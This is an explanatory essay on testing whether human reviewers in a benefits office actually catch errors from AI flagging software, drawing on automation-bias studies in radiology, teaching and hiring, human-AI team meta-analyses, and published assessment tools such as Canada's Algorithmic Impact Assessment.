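Airports have used this kind of testing for more than two decades, under the name threat-image projection. While a security officer looks at X-ray pictures of passengers' bags, software occasionally inserts the image of a gun, knife or bomb into one of them. If the officer spots the weapon and presses a button, the software reveals that it was artificial and removes it so the officer can check the real bag. If the officer misses the weapon, a message points it out. Supervisors can use the accumulated results to see which kinds of threat officers miss and what training they need.

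Most officers will rarely, if ever, see a real bomb in a bag, so nobody can tell from their ordinary results whether they would recognise one. Inserted images provide enough known threats to measure this under normal working conditions, and they give officers practice and immediate feedback. Reviewers at the benefits office get hardly any feedback from their ordinary work, because many wronged claimants never object.

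The method has weaknesses that would also apply in an office. Officers may learn to recognise the stock images, and good results with familiar weapons don't show that they would notice a new one. Inserted threats also measure only how often officers catch threats. An officer who stopped every bag would get a perfect score, so supervisors also need to know how often each officer stops harmless bags.

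The comparison is imperfect because the basic airport test measures whether people notice something in a picture, while a reviewer at the benefits office also has to resist a recommendation already on the screen.

### Experts who receive wrong advice

Experiments on automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output without enough checking, usually work like a seeded-error test. For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for classifying findings in breast images. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI. The first ten suggestions were right, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were deliberately wrong.

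| Radiologists | Correct rating when the suggestion was right | Correct rating when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced group had only five members, according to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) notes that the AI was simulated, that real systems err far less often than 12 times in 40, and that the readings had no consequences for patients. Every mammogram also came with a suggestion, so the experiment doesn't show how well the radiologists would have done without one. The experiment is strong evidence that experts can follow wrong advice, but its percentages are a poor estimate of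 what happens in a clinic.

In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans twice, once with AI findings and once without. On scans where the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm (a bulge in a blood vessel), inexperienced readers rated the scan unremarkable in 23.3% of readings with AI, compared with 63.3% without it. Very experienced readers did so in 63.3% of readings both with and without AI. Each percentage is based on only 30 readings. Together with the mammography results, these results suggest that experience partly protects reviewers from following the AI's errors, but an office can't assume that its senior staff are immune.

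A system can also mislead people by marking nothing. Sánchez describes a study in which ten readers from the British breast-screening programme examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers that the AI had missed, the readers found a median of 71% without AI and 39% with it. A test containing only wrong flags would not detect this effect, so an office that shows reviewers unflagged claims should also plant irregular ones among them.

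### Harsh mistakes and lenient ones

For the benefits office's claimants, the worst errors are wrong flags, and people may be less likely to correct an AI when it is too harsh. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked education experts to revise a deliberately wrong score for a piece of student work. Dolan (2026) describes the design in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*. More than 1,300 Greek teachers each saw a score of 5 out of 10 and a checklist of what the student had got right and wrong. The correct score was 8 for some teachers, making the 5 too harsh, and 2 for others, making it too lenient. The researchers told some teachers that the score came from an AI and others that it came from a colleague.

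When the score was too harsh, teachers who thought an AI had set it gave final marks that were on average 22% further from the correct mark than those of teachers who thought a colleague had set it. When the score was too lenient, the supposed source made no detectable difference.

According to Dolan, the teachers rated the AI as less fair, less competent and less accountable than a colleague, and most said they didn't want to use it, so they had not simply trusted it more. The effect was strongest among younger, more educated teachers who were confident with technology. An office therefore can't tell whether its reviewers are vigilant by asking what they think of the software.

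The right mark was easy to work out from the checklist, and the experiment tested one task in one country. Welfare officials also differ from teachers, who may want their students to do well. But the result is a good reason to report catch rates for harsh and lenient errors separately. If reviewers caught 60% of errors that favoured claimants and 10% of errors that harmed them, an average of 35% would hide how rarely they caught the harmful ones.

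People also defer to bad advice from other people. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice lowered physicians' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert. An office that replaced its model's recommendations with a senior colleague's would therefore still need to test whether its reviewers catch errors.

### Many overrides and no better decisions

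The European Commission's experiment with hiring and lending professionals, which the EDPS cites on reviewers' intentions, shows that people can frequently override a system and still not improve its results. The experiment, reported in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), began with 528 people in Italy and Germany who acted as applicants. They added up numbers for five minutes and decided how much of a loan to repay. The researchers then trained models to predict how well applicants would do. A generic version used gender and nationality, and a fair version left them out.

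Next, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each chose between the applicants in 12 pairs. They worked with the generic AI, the fair AI or no AI, and earned more if the applicants they chose did well. The full report compares their choices with the AI's:

| Average result | No AI | Generic AI | Fair AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points repaid by the borrowers that bankers chose | 109.1 | 109.8 | 107.2 |
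| Points repaid by the borrowers that the AI recommended | – | 119.8 | 114.9 |
| Correct sums by the workers that recruiters chose | 59.1 | 59.9 | 59.9 |
| Correct sums by the workers that the AI recommended | – | 64.8 | 61.2 |

Without AI, the professionals chose no better than chance, and having an AI did not improve their choices. Even when the AI gave its strongest advice, rating one applicant two grades above the other, they picked that applicant only about 55% of the time. The careful reviewer in the benefits office had the same override rate of about 45%, but here overriding the AI did not improve the decisions.

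The Commission's summaries can give opposite impressions of this result. EU Policy Lab's *Fair decision-making* (2024) reports that the professionals "largely ignored AI advice". The Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) reports that they were just as likely to follow the AI whether or not it was programmed for fairness. Both statements are true because the professionals followed the two versions equally rarely. In a shorter paper on the experiment, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, the researchers call this algorithm aversion rather than automation bias, meaning that people tended to reject the system's advice.

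The advice still affected whom professionals chose. Professionals without AI tended to favour women, but those with the fair AI did not. The generic AI, which preferred men and Germans, led male professionals to favour men and made professionals overall less likely to choose Italians. So people who reject much of a system's advice can still absorb some of its bias, and an office needs to compare results for different groups as well as count overrides.

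Gaudeul and colleagues also asked participants how much they had relied on the AI. The answers were not significantly related to how often participants followed it.

The experiment is weaker evidence about everyday work because age, income and a short interview score give little basis for predicting how fast someone adds numbers, and some of the professionals found the task unfamiliar. The AI's advantage may also be overstated, because the researchers did not test the models on a separate group of applicants.

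### Wrong answers from language models

Early experiments suggest that people also follow the mistakes of language models. In a trial that Sánchez reviews, 44 physicians worked through six written cases and could consult a language model's suggestions. The researchers planted serious errors in the suggestions for three of the cases given to half of the physicians, who then reasoned less accurately than the other half. All 44 had completed a 20-hour course in using AI. The course evidently didn't prevent the errors from affecting them. It may have reduced the effect, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

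Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave call the uncritical adoption of an AI's answer "cognitive surrender". In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), they report three experiments in which 1,372 people solved puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. Participants could consult an AI assistant that the researchers had secretly set to answer some puzzles correctly and others incorrectly. In the first experiment, accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than without an assistant when the AI was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Paying people for correct answers and giving them feedback did not remove the pattern.

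"Surrender" may be too strong a word for some of this behavior. Someone who has found an assistant reliable can reasonably accept its answer without reworking it, just as most people accept a calculator's total. The experiments show that people often fail to notice when this trust is misplaced. That failure matters to an office whatever its cause, because the claimant still loses her income.

People with access to a good model don't necessarily use it well, either. Sánchez describes a trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed difficult written cases with or without GPT-4. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could be due to chance, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. GPT-4 is now several generations old, and newer models may be right more often, but that doesn't by itself make users better at spotting their errors.

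### When people and AI do better together

These experiments would be misleading if they were the only evidence, because researchers looking for automation bias design tasks that can reveal it. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together.

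On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than either people or the AI alone, whichever was better. When people alone outperformed the AI, the combination did 0.46 standard deviations better than people alone. When the AI alone outperformed people, the combination did 0.54 worse than the AI alone.

In one of the experiments, people identified birds in pictures with 81% accuracy and the AI with 73%, and together they reached 90%. In another, people judging whether hotel reviews were fake were right 55% of the time and the AI 73%, but together they were right only 69% of the time. One plausible explanation for the difference is that people who are good at a task can also tell when the AI is wrong. People and AI together also did better at creating things, such as text or images, than at making decisions, although only about a tenth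 of the results came from creative tasks.

The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, so few of them involved today's language models. Expecting a team to outperform the better of the person and the model working alone is also a demanding standard, and an office may need a person to decide for reasons other than accuracy. Still, an office can borrow the design. On the 1,000 flagged claims, the model alone is right 50% of the time, the careful reviewer 85% and the new team 54%. The test of explanations can also measure how well reviewers do alone, if it includes files shown without a flag. If they were right 70% of the time, the flag would be making the new team's decisions worse.

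AI support has also helped doctors find more disease outside the laboratory. Sánchez reports on the Swedish MASAI trial, which randomly assigned 105,934 women to breast screening with AI support or to the usual reading by two radiologists. AI support raised the number of cancers found from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and reduced the reading workload by 44%. Cancers that appeared between screening rounds were no more common with AI support, which suggests that it didn't lead radiologists to miss a larger number of dangerous tumours. In a trial with 685 colonoscopy patients, doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 54.8% of patients when software pointed out suspicious growths and in 40.4% without it.

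In both trials, the software pointed to something a doctor could check by looking. Sánchez suggests that this explains the benefit but regards it as an untested hypothesis. Neither trial planted errors, so the results don't show how often doctors corrected the AI. They do show whether the process with AI, as a whole, works better than the one it replaces. An office that could randomly assign claims to the two processes could find this out for itself by investigating a sample from each.

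### Losing the ability to check

A reviewer who passes a test this year may fail it after relying on the software for longer. Sánchez found only one study that directly measured such a loss of skill in medicine. It compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors in Poland performed without AI before and after their clinics introduced it. The doctors found an adenoma in 28.4% of these colonoscopies before the introduction and 22.4% after.

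The study compared two three-month periods, so a change in patients or season could explain some or all of the fall. It also doesn't show that any loss would last. But it suggests that a seeded-error test would be more useful if reviewers also judged some files every year without seeing the software's output. If their accuracy on those files falls, they may be losing the knowledge they need to correct the software.

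An office would notice only a large decline this way. The Polish study covered 1,443 procedures, yet the true fall could have been anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. With 100 files a year, the benefits office could easily miss a fall of 6 points.

### Limits of planted errors

Reviewers who suspect a test may check more carefully than usual. Comparing the test results with everyday figures can reveal this. In the benefits office, the test results implied 60 overrides a year, which matched the actual number. If reviewers had instead overturned 40 of the 100 planted wrong flags and 8 of the right ones, the office would expect 240 overrides in a normal year. Only 60 actual overrides would then suggest that reviewers had recognised the planted files or that those files were unusually easy.

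Planting errors also makes errors more common, which can make people more alert. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found in 2005 that people searching for objects in cluttered images missed 7% of them when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in 100 did. Suppose 10 of the 1,000 flags from another office's model are wrong. If that office adds 100 wrong flags, its reviewers will see errors ten times as often, and the test will probably overstate the share of errors they normally catch. Adding only 20 a year would distort their work less, but planting 100 would take five years, and by then the model and many of the reviewers may have changed.

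Discretionary decisions, such as whether a claimant had a good reason for sending a form late, may have no known right answer, which makes it hard to plant an error. The office could use only cases on which several independent experts agree, but these are likely to be the easier ones. It could also plant errors of fact or law in discretionary cases, such as a wrong date, but this would not test how reviewers use their discretion. If 10 of the 100 flags the office counts as wrong are actually right, a perfect reviewer will appear to catch only 90% of the errors.

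Some errors are also hidden from every reviewer. According to Sánchez, hundreds of American hospitals used a model that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone evaluated it independently. When researchers later tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors saw one alert at a time and couldn't tell how many cases the model missed. A seeded-error test therefore can't replace the random check of unflagged cases.

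Rare errors are the hardest to test for. To estimate a catch rate c to within d either way, with 95% confidence, an office needs roughly

n = 1.96² × c × (1 − c) / d²

planted errors. If reviewers catch about half of the errors, this comes to 96 for a margin of 10 percentage points and 384 for a margin of 5. Comparing individual reviewers is harder still. If each of ten reviewers gets ten wrong flags, one who catches five has a true catch rate somewhere between about 24% and 76%, so a ranking of the reviewers would mostly reflect luck.

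Real errors may also be hard to find in such numbers. If a model is wrong once in 200 flags, the office would have to investigate about 20,000 flags to collect 100 mistakes, which would take 20 years. Offices that use the same model could pool their known errors, with personal details removed. Staff could also create errors by altering facts in real files, though these may be easier to spot than the model's own. If neither method produces enough cases, the office can report only a wide range for its catch rate and should not count on its reviewers to stop that kind of error.

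## Weighing the criteria against each other and against accuracy

An assessor who has tested all four criteria has four findings, but the office needs a single answer about whether to use the process. Suppose the tests of the new team at the benefits office, whose reviewers catch only 10% of wrong flags, gave these results:

| Criterion | What the assessor found | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | 90 of 100 explanations matched what the model did | 90 |
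| Traceability | An outsider could rebuild 95 of 100 decisions | 95 |
| Relevance | 85 of 100 files held every decisive fact and nothing improper | 85 |
| Human control | Reviewers overturned 10 of 100 planted wrong flags | 10 |

### Why an average hides failure

The four scores average 70, so the process would pass with a pass mark of 60, even though 450 people a year wrongly lose their payments. Good records may help an appeals official correct some of these mistakes later, and a faithful explanation shows the reviewer why the model flagged a claim. Neither helps a claimant whose reviewer accepts a wrong flag and who never appeals.

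Changing the weights moves the problem elsewhere. If a criterion has weight w, with all the weights adding up to 1, a process that scores 0 on it and 100 on everything else still averages

100 × (1 − w).

With equal weights, that is 75. If the assessor gave human control a weight of 40% and the other criteria 20% each, the new team's process would fall to 58 and fail. But with those weights, a process could score 80 without using any relevant information.

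The alternative is to set a minimum for each criterion and pass a process only if it meets all of them. This follows the principle from decision analysis that a decision is no better than its weakest requirement. Each minimum should be based on the harm a failure would do. If the office can accept at most 100 wrongly stopped payments a year, its reviewers have to catch at least 80% of the 500 wrong flags. The office also needs a limit on how many correct flags they overturn.

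Chance matters more when a process has to meet minimums. If each of four independent tests wrongly fails a sound process 5% of the time, the process has a 19% chance of failing at least one (1 − 0.95⁴). The office should therefore repeat a narrowly failed test with new cases. A narrow pass is just as uncertain. If reviewers catch 82 of 100 planted errors, their true catch rate could be anywhere from about 73% to 88%. To be reasonably sure of a true rate of at least 80%, the office would have to require 88 catches.

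If nobody has tested a process against a criterion, the process should count as failing it. An average score across the criteria is useful for choosing between two processes that meet every minimum.

### Four possible verdicts

| Verdict | Evidence that leads to it | What the office does next |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | The process meets all four minimums and works at least as well as the one it replaces | Uses it and sets a date for new tests |
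| Accept with changes | The process misses a minimum, but the office knows why and can fix the fault before anyone suffers a serious effect | Fixes the fault and repeats the failed test before relying on that step |
| Treat as solely automated | Reviewers hardly ever correct the software, but it is accurate enough alone and the process meets the other three minimums | Finds a legal ground, adds the safeguards for automated decisions and stops presenting the review as protection |
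| Stop | Nobody catches serious errors, the office can't remove an improper input, or it has no legal ground | Returns to an acceptable process and rechecks past decisions |

Treating a process as solely automated can be sensible when, for example, a tax assessment only repeats undisputed figures. It would not make the new team's process acceptable, because half of the model's flags are wrong. The office should stop using those flags to stop payments. It could keep the model only for choosing which files to open, give reviewers access to payslips and more time, and test the reviewers again.

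A supplier has little reason to worry about an assessment that can't lead to its system being stopped. *Roles of Standardised Criteria in Assessing Societal Impact of AI*, by Skoric, Ghebreab and Sileno, lists questions for judging an organisation's impact assessments. They include whether the organisation can halt development or use if a system proves too harmful or nobody can reduce the harm, and whether independent assessors carry out the work. The benefits office should settle both points before testing, since abandoning a system becomes harder once the office has paid for it and moved its staff elsewhere.

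### When the criteria conflict

Human control can reduce accuracy. With p again the share of outputs that are right, c the share of wrong outputs that reviewers overturn and m the share of right ones, review increases the number of correct decisions only if

(1 − p) × c > p × m.

The careful reviewer corrects 80% of wrong flags (c = 0.8) and wrongly changes 10% of right ones (m = 0.1). With half of the 1,000 flags wrong, this reviewer corrects 400 errors and introduces 50. If the supplier improved the model until 95% of its flags were right, the same reviewer would correct 40 errors and introduce 95. Once more than about 89% of flags are right, the review adds more errors than it removes.

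That calculation treats all errors as equally bad. If wrongly stopping a payment is three times as bad as missing an irregular claim, the 40 corrections count as 120 and outweigh the 95 mistakes. The office can't avoid choosing such a weight, and it should publish the one it uses.

Reviewers also make results less consistent. The careful reviewer accepts 20% of wrong flags. If chance determines which ones, two claimants with identical files and the same wrong flag will get different results 32% of the time (2 × 0.2 × 0.8). Without a reviewer, both would always lose their payments, which is consistent but worse for them.

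Some differences in treatment are also justified. In *Better together*, Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025) give the example of a teacher who extends a deadline after learning that a struggling student is caring for siblings. A rule that treated all late work alike would be more consistent but less fair. An assessor can tell such cases from arbitrary ones by checking whether the reviewer recorded a relevant fact that explains the difference.

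Simplifying an explanation can make it less faithful to the model. HealthExec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'* reports an objection by Boris Babic and colleagues, similar to Rudin's, that a simpler model fitted to an opaque model's outputs can get those outputs wrong. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* replies that an approximation can still help clinicians understand how a system behaves, make more accurate decisions with it and justify those decisions.

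The two positions are compatible, because an approximation can be useful in most cases and misleading in a few. A reasonable rule is to leave out a factor only if knowing it would not change what the reader does. In the earlier two-factor example, the model flagged a claim only because undeclared earnings and a new bank account occurred together. A reviewer who sees just "undeclared earnings" may trust the flag too much, so the screen should show both factors.

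Schöffer found that people viewed an automated system more favourably when they received more information about it, and he warns that a dishonest designer could exploit this.

Fuller records can intrude on privacy. *Algorithmic decision-making based on machine learning from big data* considers this and other objections to full transparency, including that people may game a published algorithm and that companies may lose a competitive advantage. Much of this harm comes from showing the records to everyone, so the office can give appeals officials and auditors access to individual records and publish only totals. To decide whether it needs a particular detail, it can remove that detail from a sample of records and see whether an outsider can still rebuild the decisions.

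Spending more time on each case can make everyone wait longer. If each check in the benefits office took 45 minutes instead of 30, the same 500 reviewing hours would cover only about 667 of the 1,000 flags, and by the end of the year a newly flagged claimant would wait six months. That wait may be tolerable if the office keeps paying during it, but not if the claimant has no income until someone opens the file.

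To compare remedies, the office can calculate the extra hours needed to prevent one wrong stop. If the longer check raised the catch rate from 80% to 90%, it would take 250 more hours and prevent 50 wrong stops, or five hours per stop prevented. The second reviewer in the earlier comparison took 275 extra hours, which is about 3.4 hours per wrong stop prevented if the two reviewers' mistakes are unrelated, and 6.3 hours if half of the first reviewer's mistakes come from facts missing from the file. If missing facts are the main problem, asking for payslips earlier would probably help more than either remedy.

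### Whether accuracy should outweigh explanation

Some philosophers think requiring explanations leads to deaths. London notes in *Groundhog Day for Medical Artificial Intelligence* that statistical methods often outperform clinicians at diagnosis and prediction, and that clinicians overestimate their ability at these tasks.

Another argument for putting accuracy first comes from medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain. They also long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer on the plausible theory that removing more tissue would prevent the disease from returning, but clinical trials showed that the theory was wrong. These cases suggest that it is more sensible to demand a trial than an explanation, because doctors can safely use a treatment that works for unknown reasons, and a convincing explanation can lead them to harm patients.

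If 500 patients have a treatable cancer, an opaque system might find 450 of them and an interpretable one 400, with the same number of false alarms. Choosing the interpretable system would mean missing 50 more cancers, so its supporters have to show how those 50 patients would benefit. *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* quotes the charge that preferring interpretable systems may be a "lethal prejudice". It answers that clinicians may prefer a system they can interpret to a more accurate one, which gives designers a reason to build the interpretable one. This reply is persuasive if clinicians ignore systems they can't interpret, because an accurate system doesn't help patients when nobody uses it. If clinicians would use the opaque system, their preference alone is a weak reason to accept the missed diagnoses.

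In 2015, Rich Caruana and colleagues reported that a pneumonia model rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than others. The prediction was accurate because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the extra care saved many of them. A hospital that used the model to decide who could do without intensive care would have put them in danger. Seeing how the model treated asthma helped people notice the problem. But the underlying fault, which higher accuracy would not have fixed, was that the model predicted deaths under existing care, while the hospital needed to know who would die without intensive care.

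The argument for accuracy is therefore strongest when the measured outcome is the one that matters, becomes known soon, and doesn't depend on the earlier decision. Even then, someone has to test the system against ordinary practice in the setting where people will use it. Blackman, who reviewed both sides of the medical debate, finds a compelling case against opaque systems that act autonomously, but not against every medical AI tool that lacks explainability.

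A benefits office is further from meeting these conditions. It doesn't know how many irregular claims it misses, and people disagree about what "irregular" should include. A claimant may also need to dispute a decision, so she has an interest in the reason for it that a cancer patient may not have in how the software read a scan. Explanation and accuracy may not conflict here, because Rudin argues that a readable model is often about as accurate as an opaque one when the data are facts in a table.

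### Whether machines face a double standard

John Zerilli, Alistair Knott, James Maclaurin and Colin Gavaghan argue in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019) that critics expect more of machines than people can deliver. A loan officer may like an applicant within seconds and later cite the applicant's employment history, sincerely believing that it was the reason. Nobody expects the officer to explain the decision by describing his brain activity. Zerilli and his colleagues want automated decisions to be transparent, but suspect that people overestimate how transparent human decisions are. According to Emma Young (2022), Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues similarly think people demand more explanation from algorithms because they wrongly believe that they understand how other people decide.

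In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill rejects the argument that it is a mistake to want opaque AI to be more transparent because it is already at least as transparent as human decision makers. Even if AI is already that transparent, wanting more isn't necessarily a mistake. Two equally opaque decision makers can do different amounts of harm, and it may be much easier to make one of them less opaque.

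The most important difference is scale. Creel and Hellman (2021) argue in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* that arbitrary decisions usually become a moral problem only when many organisations use the same algorithm, or different algorithms based on the same data, because the same person may then be rejected by all of them. Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject 20% of suitable applicants. If their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that all ten reject a given suitable applicant is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. If all ten use the same software, the chance is one in five, even though each employer's error rate is unchanged.

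Software also needs more thorough testing before use because it repeats an error in every similar case. Robodebt wronged hundreds of thousands of people by averaging their annual incomes, while an official who did this to one person would have wronged only that person. But scale isn't a reason to prefer people in every case, because a programmer can correct a faulty formula for everyone at once, which is easier than correcting a habit shared by hundreds of officials.

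Contestability supports a more modest demand. A claimant can usually dispute a result without knowing the internal workings of the official or software that produced it. But if the software matched her with another woman's earnings record, someone has to be able to find the technical fault, and an ordinary reason such as "you earned too much" would conceal it. Inspecting software also raises fewer objections than examining an official's mind, because software has no privacy of its own.

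The argument from responsibility is that somebody must answer for harm. Corrêa and colleagues point out that AI systems have no legal personality, can't compensate a victim and aren't deterred by liability. This is a good reason to make an organisation and its managers answerable, but a weaker one for putting a reviewer on every case, especially given Green's objection that a reviewer who can't catch errors may only lend legitimacy to a flawed system.

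The double-standard argument is therefore right about reasons. Officials and software should both have to give reasons that a person can dispute, and an office should distrust either if the stated reason doesn't match what changes the result. But the argument is wrong about testing. Software that decides thousands of cases should be tested more than one official, and it can be, because an analyst can run it on thousands of altered files without fatigue affecting the results.

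### Comparing the process with the one it replaces

A flawed AI-supported process may still be better than the human-only process it replaces. *System Cards for AI-Based Automated Decision Systems* (Gursoy and Kakadiaris, 2022) cites research suggesting that professional judges are unreliable and not especially good at assessing the risk defendants pose. In one of the cited studies, William Austin and Thomas Williams (1977) gave 47 judges the same written cases, and the recommended sentences for one burglary ranged from 30 days to five years.

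Gursoy and Kakadiaris also cite a 2018 study of bail by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues. It estimated that following an algorithm's advice could reduce the number of people jailed by 42% without increasing crime, or reduce crime by 24.8% without jailing more people. These figures assume that judges follow the advice, which real judges often don't. They also depend on estimates of what jailed defendants would have done if released.

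A lone judge or official is often the wrong comparison in any case. Organisations have long used written rules, committees and appeals to limit individual arbitrariness, so the assessor should compare the whole old procedure with the whole new one. Suppose the benefits office used to open 1,000 files at random. About 80 would be irregular. If officials stopped 90% of those payments and wrongly stopped 2% of the other 920, the comparison would be:

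| Process | Rightly stopped | Wrongly stopped | Share of stops that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials check random files | 72 | 18 | 80% |
| Careful reviewer checks the model's flags | 450 | 100 | 82% |
| New team checks the model's flags | 490 | 450 | 52% |

The careful reviewer's process finds about six times as many irregular claims as the old one, and its stops are about as reliable, but it also wrongly stops more than five times as many payments. Whether that is an improvement depends on how the office weighs money against mistakes and how well it corrects its mistakes. The new team's process finds slightly more irregular claims but wrongs 25 times as many people as the old one, which is hard to defend on any reasonable weighting.

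The office should test the old and new processes in the same way. It can plant errors in the old process too, and have two officials independently judge the same 100 closed files to see how often they disagree. Almost any software would look bad if the office compared measured failures in the new process with favorable memories of the old one, and would look good if the office compared the supplier's best results with those of the worst official.

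### What published assessment tools measure

Gursoy and Kakadiaris propose a benchmark with 56 criteria for auditing decision systems that learn from labelled examples. They arrange the criteria in a grid. The rows cover data, model, code and the system as a whole, and the columns cover development, assessment, mitigation and assurance. Canada's federal departments have to complete a questionnaire described in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2026), with 65 questions on risk and 41 on measures to reduce it. Both tools touch on all four criteria, but they do so unevenly:

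| Criterion | 56-criterion benchmark | Canada's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Whether experts and ordinary people can understand the model's results | Whether the algorithm can explain its outputs and the system produces reasons |
| Traceability | Logs of inputs, outputs, model files, times and operators | Audit trails |
| Relevance | Data documentation, label quality, and protected attributes and their proxies | Data quality, bias and accuracy |
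| Human control | Policies and mechanisms for intervening, and operator training | Human involvement, which the related directive requires according to impact level |

Much of this evidence consists of documents. The benchmark does cover performance, such as the system's accuracy and its resistance to hostile inputs. Its explainability test is also demanding, because people must be able to work out how a different fact would change the result. But for human oversight, an auditor checks whether suitable policies and mechanisms exist. The new team's process could pass with a good manual and a working override button even if its reviewers missed 90% of wrong flags. Gursoy and Kakadiaris also say the benchmark is unsuitable for rule-based systems that don't learn from data, so it would be a poor fit for something like Robodebt's averaging.

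The Canadian assessment has wider coverage. According to a Government of Canada guide (2025), the directive behind it applies to any system that makes or supports an administrative decision about a client, so a careful reviewer would treat the benefits office as covered. Departments complete the questionnaire when design begins and again before the system goes into use, and they publish the result.

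Its scoring works like a weighted average. Risk answers add up to at most 169 points and mitigation answers to at most 77. If a project earns at least 80% of the mitigation points, the tool deducts 15% from its risk score. The resulting score, as a percentage of the maximum risk score, places the project in one of four impact levels. A project with 90 risk points and 61 mitigation points scores 53%, which is level III, or high impact. One more mitigation point would take it past the 80% threshold and lower its score to 45%, which is level II, or moderate impact. That point could come from privacy measures even if the risk concerned people losing their income.

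This matters less than it would in a final verdict on the system, because the level only determines which safeguards a department must add, but those safeguards still affect people. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a machine-learning tool that helps manage benefit claims show 30 risk points and the lowest impact level, for which the directive required neither peer review nor notice. Departments that don't know an answer must choose the option with the lowest score, so on questions about risk, a project looks safer when its team knows less about it.

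Neither tool comes with evidence that systems that do better on it produce better decisions. Gursoy and Kakadiaris asked a focus group of experts in law, policy and technology whether the criteria were essential and complete. This tests whether the list covers what experts consider important, not whether it predicts errors. Gursoy and Kakadiaris also reject a single score or pass mark that ignores a system's legal and social context. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat says it based its tool on best practices and consultation, and the team responsible calls it a work in progress, according to the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground*. Skoric and colleagues find no agreement on what makes an impact assessment "high-quality", and cite a review of 38 methods that differed considerably in procedure and in the issues they covered.

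Someone could check whether such a tool works by scoring 40 offices with it and then running the same seeded-error, reconstruction and notice tests in each. If offices with high scores caught no more errors than the rest, the tool would be measuring paperwork rather than how well reviewers catch errors. Until someone does this, an office can use the published lists to find questions it has overlooked, but it has to measure for itself what share of errors its reviewers catch.
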